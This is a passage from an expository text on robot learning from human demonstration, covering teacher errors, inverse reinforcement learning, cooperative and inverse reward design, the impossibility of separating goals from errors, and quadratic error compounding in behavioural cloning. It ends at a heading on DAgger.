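A step that changes nothing needs no mapping, which removes one source of error. How the teacher gives the demonstration determines which steps still need a mapping. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, describe the drawbacks of each method.

| Method | Record mapping | Embodiment mapping | Main cost |
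|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, including kinesthetic teaching | Not needed | Not needed | Hard on robots with many joints; sometimes unnatural or unsafe |
| Shadowing: the robot follows the teacher and logs its own sensors | Needed | Not needed | The robot must already be able to track and follow the teacher |
| Sensors on the teacher's body | Not needed | Needed | Special equipment that few people outside laboratories have |
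| Watching the teacher with cameras | Needed | Needed | The robot has to infer the most |

Shadowing is the least familiar of these methods. In one experiment that Chernova and Thomaz describe, a robot learned to get through a maze by following an identical robot. In another, a robot recorded a person's route and then drove it, logging what its own sensors detected on the way. For the third method, researchers used a suit that measured 35 of a person's joint movements to teach a humanoid to drum, draw and swing a tennis racket. The humanoid had only 30 joint movements, so someone had to decide how to map the person's onto the robot's.

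The table makes teleoperation look better than it is. An operator standing in the room can see things behind the robot that its cameras miss, so the data record her decisions without the information behind them. Some researchers therefore had the operator work only from the robot's camera feed. This makes the task harder for her, but the robot then has access to everything she saw.

Touch causes a similar mismatch. A teleoperator does not feel the object directly, and *SEED-UMI* (2026) reports that the replayed movement can press too hard and damage fragile objects. Its remedy is an exoskeleton that the person wears first and the robot wears afterward. The robot makes exploratory movements to learn which joint positions produce which exoskeleton readings, then replays each demonstration while touching the real object. *SEED-UMI* uses the differences between the person's readings and the robot's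 to correct the mapping.

Engineers have usually written the embodiment mapping by hand for each robot, and *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) proposed inferring it at least partly automatically. Breazeal and colleagues had already found a way for a robot to learn the mapping for facial expressions. The robot made a series of faces and a person imitated them, which gave the robot pairs of what it saw and what its own motors were doing. It could then imitate the person. The problem persists, and *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) calls it particularly acute for robots that learn from videos of people, who look and move differently from the robot.

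Teacher and robot also need a correspondence when the teacher scores the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating. Kaiser, Klingspor and Friedrich point out in *Human-Agent Interaction and Machine Learning* that either the teacher must know the learner's range of rewards or the learner must know what the teacher means by "good" and "bad". They add that the teacher must know the robot's limits, since it is pointless to teach it to position a cup more precisely than its motors allow.

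### How teachers go wrong

Even a perfect mapping would pass on the teacher's mistakes. Kaiser, Friedrich and Dillmann addressed these mistakes in a 1995 workshop paper, *Obtaining Good Performance from a Bad Teacher*. Chen's *Constructing Task-Level Assembly Strategies in Robot Programming by Demonstration* lists the five sources of error that Kaiser et al. recognised.

A demonstration can be flawed in five ways. A teacher placing a cup may make an *unnecessary* movement, such as tapping the rim, or an *incorrect* one, such as knocking the saucer aside. An action is *unmotivated* if the robot cannot sense the reason for it, as when the teacher pauses because she hears the kettle switch off and the robot has no microphone. The *choice of scenario* may leave unclear when an action applies. Finally, the teacher may have a *wrong intention*: she means to do what she demonstrates, but it is wrong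 because she doesn't know enough about the task.

Unmotivated actions are a failure of the record mapping. Better teaching technique won't remove them, because the teacher is doing the task correctly. They also occur when people who write example answers for a language model know things that the model does not.

Argall and colleagues looked at the resulting data instead of the teacher's behaviour, and identified three problems:

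- *Undemonstrated states* are situations the teacher never showed, such as ALVINN's view from the edge of the road.
- *Ambiguous demonstrations* give different answers for the same situation. If a teacher sometimes moves the cup to the left of a vase and sometimes to the right, a learner that averages the two will hit the vase.
- *Unsuccessful demonstrations* do not achieve the task.

These problems can occur even when every single movement is competent. The two routes round the vase are both fine.

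Most methods have treated teachers' faults as random noise. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, tested that assumption with 40 non-experts who carried out a long robot task in a public space. The researchers recreated the set-up in simulation, labelled every demonstration, and found that departures from good performance were systematic and fell into four types: exploration, mistakes, alignment and pauses. This limits the clean-up effect seen in the flight simulator, because averaging does not remove a hesitation that most people show at the same point.

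### What several demonstrations reveal

Delson and West observed that people carrying an object through a field of obstacles weave where the gaps are wide. This inconsistency is unnecessary, but it can be useful because it suggests where there is room to spare. Delson (1994), in *Robot Programming by Human Demonstration*, therefore compared several demonstrations to deal with unnecessary motion.

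Calinon and Billard used variation more generally, to find out what matters in a task (*constraint extraction*). The teacher demonstrates several times with the objects in different places. For each step $t$ and each object $j$, the robot computes the hand's average position relative to that object, $\mu_{j,t}$, and its variance across the demonstrations, $\sigma^2_{j,t}$. With the objects now at new places $o_j$, a simple version of the method chooses the hand position $h_t$ that minimises

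$$\sum_j \frac{\lVert h_t - (o_j + \mu_{j,t})\rVert^2}{\sigma_{j,t}^2}.$$

This is a metric of imitation in which the variance sets the weights.

Suppose that, when the cup lands, the hand's position varies across demonstrations with a standard deviation of half a centimetre relative to the saucer and 10 centimetres relative to the cup's starting point. The method then gives the saucer 400 times as much weight as the starting point. If the landing places based on each are 20 centimetres apart, the robot puts the cup about half a millimetre from the one based on the saucer. Early in the movement, when the hand is reaching for the cup, the starting point gets more weight. The method resolves the ambiguity in the block experiment, provided the teacher moved the saucer between demonstrations.

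The learning system still treats a habit that never varies as part of the skill, as happened with the pilots. Measures of demonstration quality have the same problem. Ureche and Billard proposed judging demonstrations of two-handed tasks by how well people manoeuvred the tool, how consistent they were and how well they coordinated their arms. But someone who misunderstands what the robot learns from can make the same error every time and still score well on consistency.

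Chen looked for errors in the overall strategy, reasoning that refining the movements of a poor one achieves little. The task was to fit the spring-loaded spindle of a paper towel holder between its two supports. One person demonstrated it six times, using several strategies. The person sometimes pushed the spindle's head straight into the left support, sometimes slid the spindle along a corner of the right support to guide it, and sometimes fitted the head last.

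Chen described each demonstration as a sequence of contacts between the spindle and the supports, and merged all six sequences into a graph. A route through the graph can start with one demonstration and continue with another wherever the two share a contact. Each link has a penalty based on the time it should take the robot, its reliability, the effort of control, and how often the person used it. The robot follows the route with the lowest total penalty. In experiments, the strategies Chen selected for a given quality, such as speed, performed better on that quality than the others.

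The fourth criterion assumes that people repeat what works and that the same things work for robots. Chen says the paper does not prove this. The assumption is probably reasonable for a practised adult with a towel holder, but Fang and colleagues' study of 40 people is a reason to be careful about extending it to beginners.

### Failures, keyframes and questions

These methods need at least some successful demonstrations. A robot can also learn from failed ones if someone tells it that they failed. Suppose a person tries four times to slide a cup onto a distant saucer. If two pushes fall short and two go too far, the right push probably lies in between, so averaging them helps. If all four fall short, the average also falls short, and the robot should avoid what the demonstrations have in common. A learner that rewards itself for similarity to the teacher would copy the failure in this second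 case. *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* set the broader aim of learning from records that mix good runs with accidents, though its methods did not fully achieve it.

Another approach is to keep errors out of the data. In ordinary kinesthetic teaching, the robot records everything once the teacher takes hold of the arm, including hesitations and corrections. With *keyframes*, the teacher moves the arm to a pose, tells the robot to store it, and goes on to the next. The robot works out the movement between the stored poses and does not record what the teacher does on the way, such as stopping to change her grip. This is close to how factory workers had used the teach pendant, except that the robot can now generalise over several demonstrations.

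Keyframes discard the path and the timing along with the errors, so they suit placing a cup better than swinging a racket. The teacher must also remember to store a pose wherever the route matters. If she forgets the pose above the saucer, the robot may bring the cup in from the side and push the saucer away. Later versions let teachers revise their keyframes over several rounds, or combine keyframes with recorded trajectories in one demonstration.

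Teachers can also correct problems as they notice them. Calinon and Billard combined two of the methods in the table above: the teacher performed the task wearing sensors and also moved the robot's arms. The teacher could watch the robot's attempts and choose the next demonstration accordingly, as Münch and colleagues had proposed in 1994. Speech helps resolve ambiguity in a demonstration. Chernova and Thomaz describe a robot that followed its teacher while listening for short cues such as "here", "take" and "drop", which it used to identify the parts of the demonstration that mattered.

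All of this relies on the teacher noticing what is missing, and a teacher who cannot see inside the robot's model often won't. The robot has better access to its own uncertainty, so it can ask. Chernova and Thomaz distinguish three kinds of question, which deal with different gaps in the data:

- In a *label query*, the robot presents a situation or a movement and asks for a judgement: "If I hold the cup like this, is that right?"
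- In a *demonstration query*, it sets up a situation and asks the teacher to show what to do there. This addresses undemonstrated states directly.
- In a *feature query*, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters: "Does the handle have to point to the right?"

One answer to a feature query can teach the robot what would otherwise take several carefully varied demonstrations. It can also show whether something the teacher does is a habit or a requirement of the task. But the robot can ask only about features it already represents, and the teacher has to be able to explain what she is doing, which skilled people often can't. Questions also try the teacher's patience, and Chernova and Thomaz list limited patience among the constraints that ordinary machine learning methods were not designed for.

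Teachers can contribute more than answers and demonstrations. When Thomaz and Breazeal let people influence a learner's next action as well as reward or punish its last one, performance improved by up to 50% compared with feedback alone. Practice of this kind matters because a robot that learns only from demonstrations is limited by its teacher's ability, as Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues explain in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2020). To do better than its teacher, the robot needs some account of what the teacher was trying to achieve.

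## Inferring the teacher's goal, 1998 to 2018

A driver who brakes on one trip and changes lane on the next often has the same reason for both. A recording of her driving shows what she did in that day's traffic, but a robot that knew her reason could work out what to do in traffic she never met. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) raised the problem of inferring the reward function behind observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for this problem and suggested using them to teach a skill to an apprentice and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

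Engineers wanted to infer the teacher's goal partly because it was hard to specify by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a highway driver trades off: following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could write down the right weights. Engineers in industry told them that they adjusted reward functions by hand until the robot behaved as they wanted. Demonstrating the task is much easier. But copying the demonstrated path, as Atkeson and Schaal's pendulum robot had partly done, does not work on a highway, because the other cars are in different places each time.

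### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose a robot knows what a perfectly competent teacher would do in every state and looks for a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal. Many reward functions fit. A constant reward, such as zero or seven everywhere, qualifies because it makes every behaviour equally good. A reward of one point for each action that matches the teacher's also qualifies.

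Many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy*. They worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, then preferred one under which the teacher's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well. But it is a heuristic, and it will make a teacher with mild preferences appear to have strong ones.

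### Matching what the teacher accumulates

Abbeel and Ng found a guarantee that does not depend on finding the right reward. They describe each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$, numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or touching another car. They assume that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights $w$ that nobody knows:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

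Now add up each feature over a whole drive, counting later moments a little less through a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and average over many drives. The result is a list of *feature expectations* for the policy $\pi$:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected total reward is just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Write $\mu_E$ for the teacher's feature expectations. If the learner's are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them, and the weights have length at most 1, then

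$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

The unknown $w$ no longer appears. A learner that spends as much time in each lane as the teacher, and hits other cars as often, does about as well as the teacher by the teacher's own standard, whatever it is.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary one. It then looks for the weights under which the teacher beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It repeats these steps until no weights give the teacher a margin above $\varepsilon$. The engineer then picks a policy from the list, or has the robot choose one at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that reproduce the teacher's totals on average.

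Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this as a contest in which one program learns to tell the teacher from the learner and the other learns to imitate the teacher well enough to avoid detection. On that reading, the weights help distinguish the teacher from the learner and need not reflect what the teacher cares about. Abbeel and Ng warn that their algorithm may never recover the true reward.

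They also proved how many demonstrations suffice. With $k$ features and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the number is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure and a poor guide to the typical case. In their test on a simulated grid with 64 features, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than direct copying needed.

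The driving test was more informative. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. The car was faster than all the other traffic, so it had to change lanes or leave the road to avoid collisions. Each pair of figures below gives the share of time spent in a collision.

| Style demonstrated | Teacher | Learner | Inferred weight on collisions |
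|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignore all cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The last two teachers collided equally often, but one was trying to hit cars and the other was indifferent to them. Their inferred weights differ by a factor of more than ten. The theory's guarantee does not cover the weights, but here they distinguished deliberate collisions from incidental ones, which a count of collisions cannot do. This was possible because the features included both the lane and the distance to the nearest car. If the teacher's reward depends on something outside the feature list, the guarantee weakens in proportion to what is missing.

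### Treating mistakes as noise

Choosing a reward by its margin works badly when the teacher is imperfect, because there may be no reward that makes her behaviour clearly the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) faced this problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn how taxi drivers choose routes, and drivers do not always take the best one.

They kept the requirement that the learner match the teacher's feature totals. Many probability distributions over routes satisfy it. Ziebart and colleagues took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as undecided between routes as the matching allows. With $\zeta$ for a path, $f_\zeta$ for its feature totals and $\theta$ for the reward weights, that distribution is

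$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}} .$$

The exponent is the path's reward. Later work often writes the same thing with a separate number $\beta$ for the teacher's reliability:

$$P(\zeta) \propto e^{\beta R(\zeta)} .$$

This is the *noisy-rationality model*, also called Boltzmann rationality. With a very large $\beta$ the teacher always picks the best option, and with $\beta = 0$ she picks at random.

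Learning means choosing the $\theta$ that makes the recorded routes most probable. The slope of the log-probability (per route) has a simple form,

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta ,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the teacher's average feature total. If the teacher drives more highway miles than the model predicts, the weight on highway miles goes up. At the best fit the difference is zero, so the totals match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The zero reward is no longer a problem either. It now predicts that the driver picks routes at random, and the records refute that.

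Suppose a driver can choose between routes of 10 and 12 minutes, and each minute reduces her reward by one unit. The model gives the quicker route a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If she takes the slower route on 12 trips out of 100, the model treats those trips as random errors and still infers that she wants to save time. But if she takes it every day because she has never heard of the quicker one, random errors can't explain her choices, and the best fit is a reward function in which she *likes* something about the slower route. The model can attribute departures from the best route only to random error or to the driver's goal, so it attributes a consistent mistake to the goal.

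The taxi data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh drivers over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. For each of 7,403 trips not used in training, Ziebart and colleagues used the model to find the most likely route between the start and the destination. On average, the predicted and actual routes matched for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method. These results show an improvement in predicting routes, but nobody asked the drivers what they were trying to achieve, so the inferred goals could not be checked against the drivers' own accounts.

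The 2008 version handled chance only approximately, by assuming it had a limited effect on behaviour. A refinement called maximum causal entropy removed that assumption. It was the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning when Gleave and Toyer wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### A helicopter that outflew its pilot

At Stanford, Abbeel, Ng and Adam Coates were teaching a radio-controlled helicopter to do aerobatics from an expert pilot's demonstrations. Even the expert could not fly a manoeuvre perfectly, but his errors tended to differ from one flight to the next. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) therefore treated each flight as a flawed recording of the same intended manoeuvre.

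Averaging the flights moment by moment fails. The pilot is faster on one attempt than on another, so the same second can fall in different parts of a loop, and the average may be a path that no helicopter can fly. In the researchers' model, the state $y_j$ recorded at moment $j$ of a flight is

$$y_j = z_{\tau_j} + \delta_j + \omega_j .$$

Here $z$ is the intended manoeuvre, $\tau_j$ is the point in it that the pilot had reached, $\delta_j$ is a slow drift in position and $\omega_j$ is random error. A further equation requires $z$ to roughly obey the physics of the helicopter. The algorithm guesses the timing, estimates the intended path, uses that path to improve the timing, and repeats.

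This method recovers a path, whereas the others recover a reward function. It has the same aim but is not inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The controller was then penalised for leaving the path. In the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The team had repeatedly failed to fly it with paths designed by hand, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt. During in-place rolls the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 for their previous system. In a complete airshow the average error fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75 after the system had learned from its own flights. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report that the pilot agreed the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

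What the pilot meant could be inferred partly from the flights, since random errors differ and cancel, but the researchers had to supply the rest. The pilot flew about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, and the team kept the five or so that were reasonably good. The drift was not random from moment to moment, so the noise term could not account for it, and the researchers added $\delta_j$ by hand. They also specified that a good flip stays in one place and that a vertical loop lies in a single plane. The recordings alone would not have been enough to rule out a habitual drift.

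### A machine that does not know what people want

Inferring the teacher's goal can make a helicopter fly better, and Russell came to see it as a way to make powerful machines safe as well. He proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. He later set out this proposal for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019).

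Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with Russell among them, turned this into mathematics. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has an awkward feature if one takes it literally. A robot that watches a person in the morning learns that coffee is rewarding, and a robot that adopts this reward wants coffee. It should want the *person* to have coffee. They therefore describe a game for two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward

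$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the human knows $\theta$, which describes what she wants. The robot's aim never changes, but its beliefs about $\theta$ do.

In such a game the human has a reason to teach, and the actions that teach best are often not the ones that perform the task best. In the paper's example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say $\theta = 0.52$, and the robot initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that she prefers paperclips, estimates $\theta$ at about 0.75 and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but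 a robot that interprets this as near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

Demonstrations from a person who is trying to teach therefore violate the assumption, made in most inverse reinforcement learning, that the teacher is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say designers should expect this. The robot also has to recognize that the person is teaching, because if it mistakes the single staple for an error, it won't learn what the person meant to show.

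Solving these games takes a lot of computation. The 2016 paper reduced them to a standard kind of planning problem under uncertainty, but with an enormous number of possible actions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made the problem exponentially easier by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their method also did not require the human to act rationally. In the larger games they could now solve, the human did teach, and the robot interpreted her actions as lessons.

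### A written reward is evidence too

Engineers who write a reward function by hand also make mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly by dirt paths, keeping off the grass. She tests her reward function in places with dirt and grass. It does not penalise lava, because she never thought of it, so when the robot later meets lava, it drives straight in.

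Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as a clue to the intended one. Alice chose weights $\tilde w$ because they produced good behaviour in the environment $\tilde M$ that she had in mind. If her true weights are $w^*$, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big),$$

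where $\xi$ is the path the robot would take in $\tilde M$ under her written reward. This is the noisy-rationality model again, applied to a person's choice of reward function. $\tilde M$ contained no lava, so a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same paths there, and Alice's choice does not tell them apart. The robot is left uncertain about lava in particular. If it also plans cautiously, avoiding ground that might be very bad, it goes round.

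In simulated worlds this worked even when the robot had no label for lava and only saw unfamiliar sensor readings. The result depends largely on the robot's caution, though. The robot has learned only that Alice's reward doesn't cover lava, not that lava is harmful, so it would be just as wary of harmless gravel. It could also ask her. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), makes the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate reward for each test environment. The robot then infers one true reward that would account for all of them.

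### Behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

All of these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018) that a machine cannot learn this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns her goals into behaviour, errors included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner yields the observed policy.

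Suppose a woman choosing between two cups takes the left one nine times out of ten. In the noisy-rationality model, these nine-to-one odds require $\beta(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. At least four explanations of her choices are consistent with this result.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful robot hands her |
|---|---|---|
| The left cup, by 1 unit | Well, with some slips ($\beta = 2.2$) | The left cup |
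| The right cup, by 1 unit | Badly, tending to take what she likes less ($\beta = -2.2$) | The right cup |
| Neither in particular | From habit, whatever she wants | Either |
| To take the left cup exactly nine times in ten | Perfectly | Each cup, in that proportion |

They predict the same choices for ever, so watching her for another ten years does not help. Nearly everyone would pick the top row, and it is tempting to say that this is because it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not favour it by enough. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other to get the policy, so $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$ for some constant $c$. Anyone who has the policy can write down the "habit" account with a few more lines: the planner ignores the reward and follows $\pi$,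 and the reward is zero. Hence

$$K(\text{habit account}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c' \;\le\; K(p,R) + c + c'$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, the true one included. The habit account is always within a fixed distance of the simplest explanation, however complicated the person is. The "perfect" account is too, and reversing both the planner and the reward costs only a couple of minus signs. The true account has to say which parts of her behaviour are errors, which the habit account can leave out, so it may well be *longer*.

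Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). He supposes that one has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of experiences. Even then, one has to work out what she wants. The most accurate model of her behaviour is the table itself, or a simulation of her brain, and neither has a part marked "values". Improving the predictions leads towards those models rather than towards one that separates her goals from her failures to achieve them. A machine needs that separation to do better than she does, since otherwise it reproduces her failures too.

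Feature matching guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the teacher, so Abbeel and Ng could ignore the true reward. The helicopter did better than its teacher, but people had to say which flights were bad and what a flip should look like.

### Replies, and the state of the programme

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and they largely agree. They rely on shared assumptions, for instance that someone who swears after dropping a cup did not mean to drop it. The result shows that a machine needs such assumptions from outside the record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because what counts as a person's interest depends partly on them. The theorem does not establish how many are needed or what happens when one is slightly wrong.

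It helps if people tell the machine what they want, but speech is behaviour too, and interpreting it also requires an assumption. The woman who reliably takes the wrong cup could just as reliably misreport her preference, so the machine has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That is a good assumption, better than the assumption that they mostly do what is best for them.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if the teacher follows the noisy-rationality model, observing her in sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. This removes most of the degeneracy Ng and Russell had found. It does not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes that the planner is known.

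One could also learn how people err on tasks where their goal is obvious, then use that error model to infer their goal on tasks where it is not. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated teachers in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Learning a model of how the teacher plans could beat assuming the wrong one, but the learnable model was only an approximation, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. They recommended that researchers build in some knowledge of human biases and learn the rest from data.

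In robotics, practical difficulties have been as much of an obstacle as philosophical ones. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* that the usual methods need a great deal of practice because they alternate between estimating a reward and training a policy on it, and that this practice can be dangerous for a car or an aircraft. However, it also teaches the learner to recover from its own mistakes.

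Language model developers adopted only part of the programme. They learn a reward from people's comparisons of answers instead of from demonstrations, commonly using the noisy rationality formula with two options. They mostly dropped the uncertainty about the reward. Once trained, the reward model usually serves as a fixed target, as Alice's reward function did for her robot before it encountered the lava.

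Theorists still start from the hidden reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer's goal as unknown to the machine and too complex to write out exactly, so the machine pursues a proxy. Researchers have also now extended the two-player game beyond toy problems. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures the person wanted. The assistant planned with a network that predicted the person's next actions and the reward, and it did better than assistants trained by imitation or by ordinary reinforcement learning. Human players in a trial needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building with its help.

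## Why copying errors compound, and how to stop them

Behavioural cloning is much simpler than working out what the teacher wants, and a clone is often accurate in the situations the teacher recorded. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that this accuracy is not enough, because a good driver never shows how to get back from the edge of the road. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, at the same university, proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the gap between the clone's performance and the teacher's can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task, so doubling the task's length can quadruple the gap.

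### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the teacher's policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the clone's error rate on the teacher's situations, meaning the average probability that it chooses a different action there. An engineer can estimate this number from demonstrations held back from training. The theorem is

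$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in situations like the recorded ones. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the clone's error rate at step $t$ of the teacher's runs.
2. After that mistake, the clone may be somewhere the teacher never went, and its training puts no limit on how badly it acts there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which comes to $T-t+1$.
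3. Multiply the chance by the cost and add up the steps. Since the $\varepsilon_t$ average $\varepsilon$, they sum to $T\varepsilon$, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon .$$

For a task of 100 steps and a clone that is right 99% of the time, $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The bound is 100, which is the cost of failing at every step.

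A three-state example from Sokolov's (2018) lecture *Behavioral Cloning* shows that a clone with a small measured error can fail for an entire run. Put in terms of driving, the teacher turns onto a road in the first step and follows it for the other 99. The clone follows the road perfectly but always gets the first turn wrong. On the teacher's runs it errs in one situation out of 100, so its measured error is 1%. When the clone itself drives, it lands in a ditch at the first step, and because no demonstration included a ditch, it does the wrong thing for the rest of the run.

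That clone is contrived, because all its errors fall on the worst possible step. Kääriäinen gave a milder case in 2006, which Sokolov also works through. A program labels a row of items that all have the same correct label. It looks at the previous label and repeats it, except for a random slip 1% of the time. During training the previous label is always correct, so the program makes one mistake per 100 items. In use it reads its own previous label, and after a slip it goes on repeating the wrong one until it slips again. The expected number of mistakes is

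$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12 ,$$

or about 29 in a row of 100.

A spam filter with a 1% error rate does not have this problem, because misjudging one email doesn't change the next one. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, identifies this as the main difference between imitation and ordinary supervised learning. He adds that $T$ can be the number of decisions over which one mistake keeps causing trouble, which may be fewer than the total.

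### Mistakes that the teacher could undo

A second theorem makes that idea exact. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then letting the teacher finish the task. Suppose that for every situation the learner reaches and every action,

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u .$$

The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Researchers call a task *recoverable* when $u$ is small. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that *its own* behaviour leads to, then

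$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon .$$

To see why, suppose the teacher makes every decision in a run, and we then hand the steps over to the learner one at a time, starting with the first. Handing over step $t$ makes a difference only if the learner errs there, which has probability $\varepsilon_t$. If it does err, the difference is at most $u$, because the teacher handles every later step. After $T$ handovers the learner makes every decision, and the expected differences add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

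With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the new bound equals $u$. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) compare walking across a wide field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. If a bad step in the field takes two steps to correct, the extra cost is at most 2 out of a possible 100. On the ridge, a bad first step can add the full 100, so the bound again permits total failure.

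The better bound holds only if the learner's error is small in situations it reaches by itself. Recordings of the teacher alone can't ensure that, so the learner needs on-policy data, which is collected in those situations. Ross and Bagnell's first method for getting such data trains a separate policy for every step. The policy for step 2 learns from what the teacher does after the policy for step 1 has acted, and so on, so each policy trains on the same mix of situations that it will meet in use. This stops errors from compounding, but one lap of the kart game they used for testing has about 1,000 steps and would need as many policies. Their second method, SMILe, starts with the teacher in control and gradually replaces her with a random mixture of learned policies. Some of these policies are worse than others, which can make the controller unstable.

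### DAgger, line by line

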